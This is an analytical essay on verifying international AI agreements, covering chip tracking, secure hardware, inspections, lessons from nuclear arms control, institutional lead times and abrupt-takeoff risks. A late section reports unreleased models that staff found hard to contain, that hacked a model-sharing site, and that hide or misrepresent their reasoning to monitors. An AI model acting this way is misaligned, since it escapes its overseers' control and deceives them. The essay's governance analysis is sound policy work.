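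Governments that refuse to show their code need something more elaborate. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative) describes how a mutually trusted data centre could work. While a model is training in one country, equipment there calculates a short string from the data and sends it to the other country. The string reveals nothing about the data, but it would no longer match if anyone changed them. Later, the first country sends the full record in encrypted form to a data centre that both countries built and guard together. Computers inside confirm that the record matches the string and run the other country's tests on it. They can also repeat a small part of the training to see whether it gives the same result, and the data centre releases only the verdict.

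The hard part of verification is trusting the hardware. Many companies help make an AI chip, and any of them could have hidden a back door in it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that two rival states could easily come to trust chips that already exist.

The strings can come from security features built into the AI chips or from separate devices. In one design, inspectors attach a small secure processor to each existing chip and seal both in a case that disables the chip if the case is opened. The processor monitors what the chip sends and receives. It can be much slower than the AI chip, so both sides could choose a simple design that they can examine.

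Inspectors don't have to identify every computation, as long as the unexplained ones are too small to add up to a forbidden training run:

unexplained computation = chips × time × speed × (1 − share explained)

If inspectors can explain 95% of a month's activity at a site with 10,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 5 × 10²³ operations remain unexplained. Koopmanschap and Barten list a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, so a month's unexplained activity could amount to half of a banned run. To rule out a banned run over a year, inspectors would have to explain more than 99% of the activity at this fairly small site. A strict limit on training is therefore much harder to check than a generous one, even when inspectors can see every chip.

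### Is the tested model the one in use?

A company could test a cautious model in front of inspectors and then deploy a more dangerous one under the same name. With good access, inspectors can attend the test, compute a hash of the model's files, and make surprise visits to check whether the deployed files give the same hash. A dishonest operator could rig the computer to report the old hash while it runs a different model, so inspectors would also want to interview staff and protect whistleblowers.

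The discreet version uses a sealed area of the chip that the chip's owner can't alter and that runs only code both sides have approved. Nvidia's H100 already has one for work that fits on a single chip. Scher and Thiergart think extending this to the many chips a large model needs may not be too difficult, but they are unsure whether any existing chip would withstand an attack by a state.

This check shows only that evaluators tested the right model. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work, published in March 2026, adds that AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. It suggests that evaluators might catch up if an agreement slowed frontier AI development. That would help the agreement last, but it would come too late to help anyone negotiate it.

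### How long would the methods take to build?

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long governments would need to design each method and put it into use.

| Method | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Chip register, satellite surveillance, inspection of chip factories | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors reading developers' code | 1–2 years |
| Limits on the links between pods of chips | 1–2 years |
| Secure processor and tamper-proof case added to existing chips | 1–3 years |
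| Sealed-area proof that the tested and deployed models match | 1–4 years |
| Chips that report their location | 2–4 years |
| New chips with stronger built-in security, in most data centres | 2–5 years |
| Mutually trusted data centre | 1–6 years |

Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could probably design and test one version of the add-on processor in less than two years, before fitting it to existing chips. All of these estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the 11 September 2001 attacks. Scher and Thiergart call some of their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates. The estimates also start from when governments begin a serious effort. No effort on that scale has begun in the two years since November 2024, so subtracting those years from the estimates would be a mistake.

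Harack and colleagues reach a similar view. They judge that nobody could verify rules on data-centre computations today, but that verification appears possible "within a few years" with serious effort. In their summary, they allow five years. Devices separate from the AI chips might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside the chips would take several years. Their answer for a joint system to detect and respond to computing emergencies, which would benefit a hotline, is "no" today and only "maybe" after five years of work.

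Others expect longer waits. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates twenty mechanisms and finds that those treaties need most are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that counters inside a chip to record how much computation it has done would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, or 5½ to 8 years in all. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, expert estimates for hardware that rival states could rely on range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

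The agreement among the more hopeful sources is weaker evidence than it looks, because the few dozen people who know this subject well read each other's drafts. Scher is one of Harack's co-authors, and both took part in the expert discussion behind the UN brief.

Part of the disagreement is about how fast new chips replace old ones. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute doubles every year and, from some date, every new chip has the required protection. After *t* years, the protected share is

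1 − 2^(−*t*)

which is half after one year and about 88% after three. Four years is pessimistic if "widespread" means most of the world's compute. But the old chips don't disappear. All 20 million of today's could still be in use, and they would be enough for many forbidden training runs. New chips therefore don't remove the need to inspect old ones or fit them with add-on processors.

Chips that can run models but not train them would make checking easier, and Scher and Thiergart want work on them to start early. According to MIRI's summary, the market for chips specialised in running models has grown since 2024. These chips would probably be inefficient at training, but a determined state might still train models on them. A treaty would need chips deliberately designed to be useless for training, and these would take at least two years to reach mass production.

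### Six layers, half of them human

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining six largely independent layers of verification, since every method has weaknesses. In principle, each layer could verify compliance without the others if fully developed.

| Layer | How it would work | What it still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chip keeps traces of its own activity for confidential analysis | Openly vetted designs, and their adoption in leading chips |
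| Network taps | Devices intercept the data that chips exchange and compare them with the declared use | Suitable taps, and a way to prove from the traffic that nothing else ran |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices show how hard the chips worked, and trusted chips rerun samples | Good predictions of the power a job should use, and tests for data built to fool the rerun |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | Evidence that they work when accomplices are few and loyal |
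| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | A reliable way to detect lies |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Findings that other countries can check |

The bottom three are the closest to ready because they need no new technology. Suppose each has a 50% chance of exposing a violation. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. But a government that assigned thirty loyal people to a secret project and kept everyone else away might defeat all three at once, which would leave the chance not much above 50%. Technical layers such as power meters are valuable because the staff's loyalty does not affect their readings.

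Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on monitoring chips in known facilities than on finding hidden ones. Yet the search for hidden chips is likely to fail first as the amount of compute needed for dangerous AI falls. Koopmanschap and Barten still don't recommend that everyone switch to finding hidden chips, because progress there may be harder.

### Should the advanced methods wait for a crisis?

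Researchers disagree about which of this work to do first. *The Scramble: getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 forum post, predicts that the important decisions will be made in circumstances like the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and about fifteen advisers had thirteen days to deal with the Soviet missiles. In its scenario, a president becomes alarmed about superintelligence, summons the heads of the AI companies and has two to four weeks to reach a rough deal with China. That deal gives the government about three months to build the tools for a lasting one. Ordinary treaties take much longer. According to the post, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to take effect.

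During those first weeks, officials would rely on what they already trust, such as spies, satellites, inspectors and export records. The post therefore recommends working now on inspection procedures, compute accounting, satellite monitoring and the terms each side might accept, and leaving tamper-proof hardware and cryptographic proofs for later. According to the post, fewer than 100 people work full-time on monitoring and verifying frontier AI, but that number could grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold once a government takes the problem seriously.

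Extra people would speed up design testing, but not the parts that need calendar time, such as producing millions of devices or getting two militaries to trust the same building. Scher and Thiergart list work that has to begin well before governments need it, including add-on processors, a mutually trusted data centre, chips that can't train models, and protection of model weights against theft. Their list also includes tracking existing chips and the chip supply chain, and *The Scramble* calls for similar work now, so the dispute is mainly about hardware and buildings.

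Suppose, as a hypothetical schedule, that an add-on processor needs 18 months of design and testing, then 12 months of manufacture and installation, and that the crisis comes 18 months from now. If nobody starts until the crisis, the rough deal has to last 30 months before the processors can replace it. If work starts at the crisis but a large increase in money and staff halves the design time, the deal has to last 21 months. If a small team starts today, the deal has to last 12 months.

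None of these is close to three months. A deal can be renewed, though, and *The Scramble* treats its three months as a rough sketch. How often both sides could renew it depends partly on what happens to chips in the meantime. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) notes that compute keeps growing during a pause, which shortens the breakout time, the time a cheater would need to gain a decisive advance. In Gan's model, the agreement can last about 26 months if the two sides also carry out matched safety research that each can verify, and about 32 if the cost of monitoring is also halved. On those figures, a rough deal could survive a late start if the money did speed up the design. Without the speed-up, it would narrowly survive or narrowly fail.

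Supporters of waiting can reply that AI systems may do much of the engineering by then. *The Scramble* mentions this possibility, which would shorten the design stage further. But the two governments would then rely on AI to build the equipment for restraining AI, and each would have to make sure that the other's AI had not planted a weakness in the design. Human engineers would need time to examine the result, unless they already had a tested prototype to compare it with.

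A deal without good checks may also collapse early, leaving less trust than before, if either side suspects cheating and can't settle the matter. *The Scramble* offers a partial answer, that the United States is far enough ahead to take the risk. It guesses that China would need 10 to 14 months to reach the point where American companies stopped, so three months of secret Chinese work would not close the gap. That reassures Washington, but a Chinese government that is already behind would worry that American companies were secretly carrying on, and would probably demand access to their largest data centres from the first day. Officials can draft the rules for such visits now, as the post recommends.

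### Inspectors inside the AI companies

A more radical answer is that governments already have what they need. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), Choussat and Khoja propose "whole-lab inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with read-only access to messages, work logs, code and records of what the chips are doing. They could question employees, walk around the data centres and use AI agents to search the company's files for anything suspicious. Most AI companies already record much of this information for their own purposes, so Choussat and Khoja think the inspectors would mainly need permission to read it.

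That would allow much finer rules than a limit on compute. To slow automated AI research, inspectors could examine the jobs that use the most compute, cap how long AI agents work without supervision, and forbid agents to start training runs on their own. They might also see whether anyone is developing better algorithms, which counting chips cannot reveal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that stopping the development of better AI requires both chip controls and limits on research. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and few people are able to push the frontier, so for now inspectors would have few places and people to watch. The scarcity of skilled people would help inspectors less if research were automated, since a company could copy an AI researcher onto machines that they have not visited.

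One objection to verification is that inspectors would learn the secrets of the companies they inspect. Choussat and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that these secrets are leaking anyway. Employees move between companies and publish their work, and a determined state can bribe insiders or break into networks. If a country raced ahead, its rival would soon obtain its methods.

This is a fair point about algorithms, but inspection could still reveal much more than spying does. Spies get fragments, often late, and have to work out which ones matter, whereas inspectors would see everything at once and could ask for explanations. They might also learn how to attack the company's systems, or what it is building for the armed forces. Russian inspectors who counted American warheads, by contrast, did not learn how to make one. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who see code could live on site,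 with restricted communication home, until what they know is out of date. With AI moving quickly, that might take only months.

Whole-lab inspection also covers only the labs that a government declares. Choussat and Khoja would look for undeclared labs by auditing chipmakers and checking satellite images and electricity use, but these methods struggle to detect small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state is actively hiding its facilities. Whether that many chips would be enough to undermine an agreement depends on how much compute dangerous research takes, and that amount falls as algorithms improve.

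Even with these gaps, the proposal weakens the claim that a slowdown must wait for years of hardware research. If governments were frightened enough, they could use people to check the largest companies within months. Better technology would mainly reduce how frightened they have to be. A president who would never let Chinese officials read an American company's code might accept a sealed device that reports only whether the company kept a promise. Without a shared scare, methods that reveal this little may be the only ones both countries would agree to.

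### Did early research pay off for nuclear test bans?

Seismology offers a long-running example of verification research. In the summer of 1958, experts from East and West met in Geneva to work out how to detect nuclear tests. They concluded that about 170 stations on land and ten ships could pick up underground explosions of around five kilotons or more. New data from American tests soon suggested that the experts had been too optimistic about telling explosions from earthquakes. The United States responded with a large research programme, Vela Uniform, which transformed a small academic field and gave about 120 stations around the world the same instruments.

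The programme did not produce a complete ban in time for the first treaty. In 1963, five years after Geneva, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned the tests that they could check from outside each other's territory, which were those in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty did not cover underground tests. The United States had asked for seven on-site inspections a year, and the Soviet Union had offered no more than three.

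The rest took decades. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons but did not enter into force until 1990. Meanwhile, American officials accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, partly because the rock under the main Soviet test site carries seismic waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, which made Soviet explosions look larger than they were. In 1988 each country let the other measure an explosion at its test site. Negotiators finished the text of a comprehensive test ban in 1996, 38 years after the Geneva meeting. That treaty is still not in force, but its monitoring network, then unfinished, detected North Korea's first test in 2006, which was smaller than one kiloton.

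The research paid off very slowly, and it is hard to say how much credit it deserves. Harack and colleagues argue that new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually made the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible. The Soviet government had also become willing to admit inspectors, which probably mattered at least as much. Better seismology reduced the number of inspections that governments needed, but they still had to agree to the remaining ones.

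The Geneva experts' experience is a reason not to leave advanced methods for later. Their first estimate was wrong, and scientists found out because they had time to collect more data. The first tamper-proof case for an AI chip will probably have a flaw too. Engineers can fix it if a red team, a group that tries to break the device on purpose, finds it in 2027. But if a rival finds it during a three-month deal, that may end the deal. Mistakes are also harder to correct in AI verification than in seismology, because chips and algorithms change every year while the rock under a test site stays the same.

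### What could be ready in two years, and what needs five?

If governments began serious work today, by December 2028 they could have a chip register, audits of chipmakers' sales, satellite coverage of large sites, protections for whistleblowers, and inspectors at chip factories and inside the leading companies. They might also have limits on the links between pods of chips, and perhaps the first add-on processors in the most important data centres. Together, these measures could verify a pause at the few largest companies and their declared data centres, but they could not rule out a secret project with tens of thousands of chips. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project now expects, only the methods that take less than a year to set up would be ready.

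Governments should allow five years or more for the methods that would make an agreement acceptable to people who don't trust each other at all. These include a data centre whose machines both countries' intelligence services accept, protected chips in most of the world's data centres, and checks discreet enough to cover military uses of AI. Large numbers of add-on processors would take around three years. They benefit most from an early start because a small team can do the slow design work now at little cost.

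The register is also urgent, for a different reason. Recording a chip as it leaves the factory requires only a database entry, but finding it three years later may require espionage. Every month without a register adds to the number of unrecorded chips that someone will have to find.

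## Is it worth starting new international institutions if only a few years remain?

Somebody has to keep a chip register and employ the inspectors. Governments could give both jobs to an existing organisation or found a new one. The time international organisations need varies a great deal, despite their reputation for slowness. Among four well-known treaties and agencies, the time from formal talks to the first practical effect ranged from under three years to thirteen.

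### How long did earlier treaties and agencies take?

People who want an international agency for AI often have in mind the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. President Eisenhower proposed the agency to the United Nations in December 1953. According to IAEA Bulletin's *Milestones in the History of the IAEA* (2016), 81 nations approved its statute in October 1956, and it entered into force in July 1957. The first inspection, at a small research reactor in Norway, took place in 1962, more than eight years after Eisenhower's proposal.

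David Fischer, who had worked for the agency from the start, explains the delay in *Looking back* (1987). He recalls that in 1957 it had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard." Countries that traded nuclear material relied on American checks, European checks, or none. American and Soviet views on inspections began to converge only in 1963, and the agency could then draw up a complete system.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) later gave the IAEA its main job of inspecting countries that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records a first American draft in August 1965. The first inspection agreement under the treaty, with Finland, took effect in February 1972, according to the IAEA's *50 years of NPT Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. The table compares these two cases with the Chemical Weapons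 Convention, which has its own inspectors, and the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

| Agreement, and when the count starts | Talks | Ratification | From entry into force to first effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA (proposal, December 1953) | 2 years 10 months | 9 months | About 5 years, to first inspection | 8–9 years |
| NPT (first US draft, August 1965) | 2 years 10 months | 1 year 9 months | 1 year 11 months, to first inspection agreement | 6½ years |
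| Chemical Weapons Convention (US draft, April 1984) | 8 years 5 months | 4 years 8 months | Under 2 months, to first inspection | 13 years |
| Montreal Protocol (first session, December 1986) | 9 months | 15 months | 6 months, to first limits | 2 years 7 months |

These starting dates favour short totals. *Treaty on the non-proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, a UN yearbook article, traces the NPT to an Irish proposal of 1958, and counting from then would double the treaty's total. The table also leaves out failed attempts. *The origins of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (Goldschmidt, 1977) recounts that governments had already tried and failed to agree on international control of nuclear energy from 1946 to 1948.

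Each agreement was delayed at a different stage. The IAEA's statute took effect in under four years, but the agency then had almost nothing to inspect. Talks and ratification for the chemical weapons treaty took thirteen years, and inspectors were at work within two months of it taking effect. An agreement that matched the fastest case at every stage would need about nine months for talks, nine for ratification and two for the first inspection. If talks began today, the first inspection would be in August 2028. That would be too late if a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027 or if OpenAI met its March 2028 target, but early compared with Ord's median date of 2038.

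### What made some stages fast?

The chemical weapons inspectors could start so quickly because a preparatory commission had used the years of ratification to write procedures and train the first group of inspectors. The NPT saved time by giving inspections to an agency that already existed. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the treaty in August 1967, and the General Assembly endorsed a final text less than ten months later.

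The Montreal Protocol had several advantages. Governments had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in 1985, so they already had a forum and a common vocabulary. A few companies made nearly all the chemicals it restricted. Governments reported their own figures, so nobody had to set up an inspectorate. The first limits were modest, and members could tighten them later without ratifying a new treaty. Only eleven countries had to ratify the protocol before it took effect, provided they accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. The 1996 nuclear test ban, by contrast, needs ratification by 44 named countries, and several of them, including the United States and China, have still not ratified it.

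AI resembles the ozone case in that a few companies in a few countries do most of the frontier work. A treaty could therefore take effect once the United States, China and perhaps a handful of others had joined. The cases differ in that chemical companies could hope to sell substitutes, and none expected refrigerants to bring a decisive advantage over a rival power. AI also has no obvious unit to regulate, equivalent to a tonne of refrigerant. Governments could limit compute, but a fixed limit permits more capability every year as algorithms improve.

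### Why have AI bodies been quicker?

Two international efforts on AI each produced something useful in about six months. In November 2023, governments at a summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI. An interim version came out in May 2024, and the first full *International AI Safety Report* followed in January 2025. In May 2024, governments meeting in Seoul agreed to form a network of national AI institutes. By the network's first meeting that November, the American, British and Singaporean institutes had tested a model together.

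The UN's scientific panel on AI took longer. A UN advisory body recommended it in September 2024, and the General Assembly created it in August 2025, as Kashmir Life's *UN Chief Urges Human Control Over AI as Global Governance Push Advances* reports. In June 2026, 21 months after the recommendation, the 40-expert panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm" and was outpacing governments' ability to adapt, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

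All three bodies would pass the lead-time test on most forecasts, but they were set up quickly partly because no government had to give up or ratify anything. Work on the report carries no right to enter a data centre, and the institutes mostly test models that developers choose to share. The speed of these bodies is therefore weak evidence about how soon governments could create one that inspects companies or orders them to stop.

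### Could governments agree on a global framework within a year?

On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks. He wants it to include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged governments to develop it within a year. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that governments should use the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum that first met in July.

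Governments can agree on a text within a year. The Montreal Protocol took nine months to negotiate, and diplomats finished two nuclear conventions within five months of Chernobyl. But the three agreements in the table that involve inspectors each took at least six years to reach a first inspection or, for the NPT, a first inspection agreement. By November 2027, governments might have common testing standards and a plan for independent oversight, but they are unlikely to have overseers at work. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor would have to do nearly all the persuading. The Trump administration also opposes strong regulation.

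The Paris Call, a declaration from a meeting President Macron hosted on 9 November, gives an idea of what governments and companies will accept now. Nine governments and nine companies signed at first, including Britain, Japan, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which gives the full text. Two weeks later Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

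Some of the commitments are firm. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build ways to shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. Policymakers promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. Everyone agrees to publish their non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format.

Other passages are much less demanding. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and consistent with existing arrangements, so a company could turn an evaluator away without breaking its word. On serious incidents, the signatories only "recognize the value" of sharing information and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. They set no deadlines, create no new body, and name no level of risk at which a company has to stop. The Paris Call is best seen as a first draft,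 because negotiators who later want a binding duty to build shutdown mechanisms can start from wording that several leading companies have already accepted.

### Do crises activate institutions that already exist?

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) doubt that governments will agree on much before a crisis. They argue that the United States has no incentive to bind its own companies by treaty, and that China cannot accept checks that give outsiders access to model weights and training processes. A crisis could change this by making it too damaging to do nothing, but they think governments respond best when they can use institutions, experts and monitoring already in place.

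Chernobyl is their best example. The IAEA was 29 years old when the reactor exploded, and it had published guidelines on emergency assistance in 1984 and on reporting accidents in 1985. The guidelines were not binding, but after the disaster, negotiators turned them into two conventions in about four weeks of talks.

The response to the financial crisis also built on existing institutions. Seven months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the G20 countries turned the Financial Stability Forum, a group of regulators founded in 1999, into the stronger Financial Stability Board. The new international rules for banks came from a committee that had been writing such rules since the 1970s.

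WannaCry, a malicious program that locked more than 200,000 computers in May 2017, is technically closer to AI. It spread around the world within a day and disrupted British hospitals. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was only about seven months old but helped coordinate the response, which suggests that even an institution started late can be useful. A security researcher stopped the spread by registering a web address that the program was checking. Countries strengthened their own cyber agencies afterwards, but the attack led to very few new international institutions.

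COVID-19 showed that international cooperation can be slow even when an institution for it already exists. The World Health Organization was more than seventy years old when the pandemic began, yet governments mostly acted separately and argued about where the virus came from. They adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, more than five years after the organisation declared an emergency.

An AI crisis could easily look more like COVID-19 than like Chernobyl. Radiation from Chernobyl could be measured all over Europe, and the banking crisis hurt every major economy at once. If an AI system cripples one country's banks, experts may argue for weeks about whether it escaped or somebody sent it, and a rival country's companies may gain from the damage. Existing AI bodies have experts but almost no authority in an emergency. Wilkinson and colleagues propose giving the national AI institutes formal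 duties in a crisis and drafting treaties in advance, in modules that governments can combine to fit whatever happens.

A few chosen cases can't show what crises usually do, and there are counterexamples. The US Congress created the Transportation Security Administration ten weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a year later it had taken over passenger screening at the country's airports. But a single government funded it and gave it legal authority. Founding an institution is harder when rival governments have to agree on who runs it, so the argument for preparing early is stronger for international institutions than for national ones.

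### What does an unfinished institution leave behind?

The IAEA's idle years were of some use. The agency set up laboratories near Vienna and in Monaco, helped developing countries use nuclear technology, and began drafting safety standards. Governments had not founded it for this work, and Fischer notes that its statute did not mention two of its main activities in this period. But when Washington and Moscow came closer together on inspections, they could give the job to an organisation that already had experienced staff.

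An even less complete institution lasted for decades. After the Second World War, governments planned an International Trade Organization, which never opened because the US Congress would not approve it. Meanwhile, 23 countries signed a stopgap tariff agreement. They applied it provisionally from 1948, with the planned organisation's interim staff as its secretariat, until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

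These cases suggest what an AI agency might leave behind even if it were never finished. Its trained inspectors could work under a bilateral deal between the United States and China. A draft text could shorten later talks, as the IAEA's guidelines did in 1986. A shared definition of a serious incident would help the US–China channel immediately. Personal contacts also help, but they fade when officials change jobs, as the Geneva dialogue on AI showed.

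An unfinished institution lacks authority. The test-ban organisation, for instance, can't send inspectors to a suspicious site until its treaty is in force. An AI agency in the same position could train people to read a company's logs but could not demand them. It also could not settle a dispute between two governments, order a company to shut a model down, or assure one government that another had kept its promise.

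### The case against starting

Fewer than 100 people work full-time on verification. If 20 of them spent two years designing an agency, that would take up about a fifth of the field's time, possibly while nobody was designing the add-on processors that inspectors will want. The loss would be only a tenth if half of their work went into definitions and procedures that other projects could use, but the whole fifth if they spent the two years on membership and budgets.

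A new institution can also make people think that somebody is dealing with the problem. In October 2019, an international index of health security ranked the United States and Britain as the two countries best prepared for a pandemic. Both then lost a larger share of their people to COVID-19 than many countries ranked below them. A minister who has signed the Paris Call may likewise feel that AI safety is being handled. The UN panel has not offered such reassurance so far, given its warning in June. An agency can reduce the risk of false reassurance by publishing a list of what it can't yet do. Governments that want credit for founding the agency would dislike such a list, so it is best to require it in the founding text.

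The third objection is that waiting for a crisis would bring more money, better people and a clearer idea of the danger. An agency designed in 2027 might prepare for the wrong disaster, and its staff might then resist changing it, which would be a bigger problem if AI takes decades to develop. Roberts and co-authors go further in *International Affairs*. They argue that proposals for ambitious new AI institutions generally don't fit geopolitical and institutional realities, and they question whether such institutions are feasible or desirable.

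This is a good argument against negotiating a complete agency now, but a weaker one against preparing for one. *The Scramble* expects a rough deal after a scare to last about three months, and governments couldn't recruit and train an inspectorate from nothing in that time, however much money they had. Better resources would also achieve more if governments already had a draft to amend. The Financial Stability Board was a new design, but its founders did not have to look for members or staff.

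The forum post *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance* adds that prevention has never been enough for complex technologies. Nuclear plants had many layers of protection before Chernobyl and Fukushima. If some kind of AI crisis is likely whatever governments do, governments will probably use their preparations even if they never finish building the institution.

### Which half-finished work is worth having?

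The value of institutional work that stops early depends on whether anybody can use it without the rest.

| Work | Value if governments never finish the institution |
|---|---|
| Definitions of incidents, common test methods | High, because any government or hotline can use them |
| Scientific assessments | High, because each edition is useful by itself |
| Training inspectors and evaluators | High while they stay in related jobs |
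| Draft treaty text | Moderate, and higher if governments can use its parts separately |
| Inspection rights | None, unless governments let inspectors in voluntarily |
| Seats, voting rules, a headquarters | None |
| Penalties for breaking the rules | None, and harmful if a government relies on them |

Much of Guterres's list, including common approaches to testing and transparency about serious incidents, would help even if the talks collapsed in the summer of 2027. Independent oversight would not, because overseers need a right to see what companies are doing.

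The order of work therefore matters a lot when time is short. Diplomats tend to fight early over items that have no value on their own. The IAEA's board met six or seven times in 1958, usually for a week, and according to Fischer it spent those sessions arguing about questions such as which delegation should represent China and whether to admit East Germany. Negotiators on AI could agree at the outset to settle test methods and incident definitions first, give them to the existing network of institutes as soon as they are ready, and decide who gets seats last.

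## Which measures fail or do harm if capability rises abruptly?

An agency that opens before transformative AI arrives may still respond too slowly. If capability rises within weeks, its staff have to notice the danger and act within weeks, but most proposals for international measures rest on an unstated assumption that they would have longer.

Gan's economic model of an AI agreement illustrates how little time there might be to act near the end of a takeoff. Gan takes several inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, in which 18 months pass between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. On the model's index of capability, AI is only 29% of the way after a year and about halfway after 15 months, so the second half of the gain takes about three months. Gan also assumes that three-quarters of the catastrophe risk falls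 in that second half. The numbers are illustrative, but in any takeoff that keeps accelerating, most of the change comes late.

### What do early warnings assume?

Incident reports help only if small failures come well before large ones. Suppose Gan's takeoff produces one serious incident for each tenth of the rise in capability. Two would happen in the first year and eight in the last six months. If each inquiry took six months, investigators would finish two of the ten before the takeoff ended. They could warn people sooner by publishing a preliminary report long before they are sure of the cause, as air accident investigators do, normally within 30 days.

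Capability thresholds have a similar weakness. Under such a rule, a company or government has to take some step, such as tightening security or stopping training, once a model reaches a set level. But capability keeps rising while people test the model and decide what to do. To act before capability reaches a dangerous level *X*, they have to set the threshold at

*X* ÷ 2^(*d*/*D*)

where *d* is the time that testing and deciding take and *D* is the doubling time, as in the hotline calculation. If *d* is six weeks and capability doubles every 3.6 months, the threshold should be at 77% of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every two weeks, it should be at one-eighth. A threshold that low would stop many harmless models, and companies would soon press officials to raise it.

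Governments could keep the higher threshold if they agreed in advance that training stops automatically when a model reaches it. The testing and deciding would then happen during the stop. Somebody would still have to measure capability often, because if it doubles every two weeks, a company that tests every four weeks could overshoot the threshold by a factor of almost four.

### What happens to bodies that need time to confer?

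An annual scientific report on AI is useful if AI has changed little by the time people read it. In Gan's scenario, a report on the state of AI after the first year would describe systems less than a third of the way through the takeoff. The next report would come out six months after the takeoff had ended.

Consensus bodies also slow down as they grow. Suppose each delegation has a 90% chance of getting instructions from its capital within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all delegations are ready within the week is 81% with two delegations, but only 35% with ten. If one of the ten also wants to delay, the chance is lower still. In an abrupt takeoff, such a body doesn't have time to work out a common position from scratch, but it can still be useful if its members have already agreed what to do and authorised someone to start.

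### What if the dangerous model is never released?

Tests before release are based on the assumption that a model becomes dangerous when the public gets it. This was a reasonable approximation while companies released their best models soon after training them, but it is less reasonable now. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. According to more than two dozen sources, many employees no longer believe the companies can release these models safely, and staff have found them difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. People at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

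The sources are anonymous, and nobody outside the companies can measure the gap, but some evidence of it is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, which would widen the gap if internal work continued at the same pace. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

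In an abrupt takeoff, the most important work AI does is AI research, which a company can do without releasing the model. Suppose a company trains a stronger model every month for its own researchers and releases one every six months. A government that tests only released models will examine one in six, and the company may already have been using that one for weeks. If the company stops releasing models, the government will examine none and record no violations.

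Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, analyse how hidden models affect a truce between two companies, and think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each company chooses a speed of development between 0 and 1, while safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is less than 1. If either company gets ahead of safety, both risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Under the truce, both develop at speed *g*. If each company learns about its rival's models only after a delay *L*, a company that breaks the truce and races can build up a lead of

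*L* × (1 − *g*)

before the rival finds out. If safety research moves at half of full speed and models stay hidden for six months, the cheat gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed progress.

How much the delay matters depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, the truce fails however short the delay is. If the risk is high enough, fear of disaster can sustain the truce however long the delay is. In between, the truce can hold only if the delay is short enough, so whether restraint is possible depends on openness about internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work inside a company, as METR's do, could shorten or remove the delay.

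Evaluators with that access could also test models before the company's own staff use them. This would solve the timing problem, but the tests could still have others. Researchers told Axios that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them.

### How often would inspectors have to look?

Inspectors can stop a country from breaking an agreement only if

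time between inspections + time to respond < breakout time

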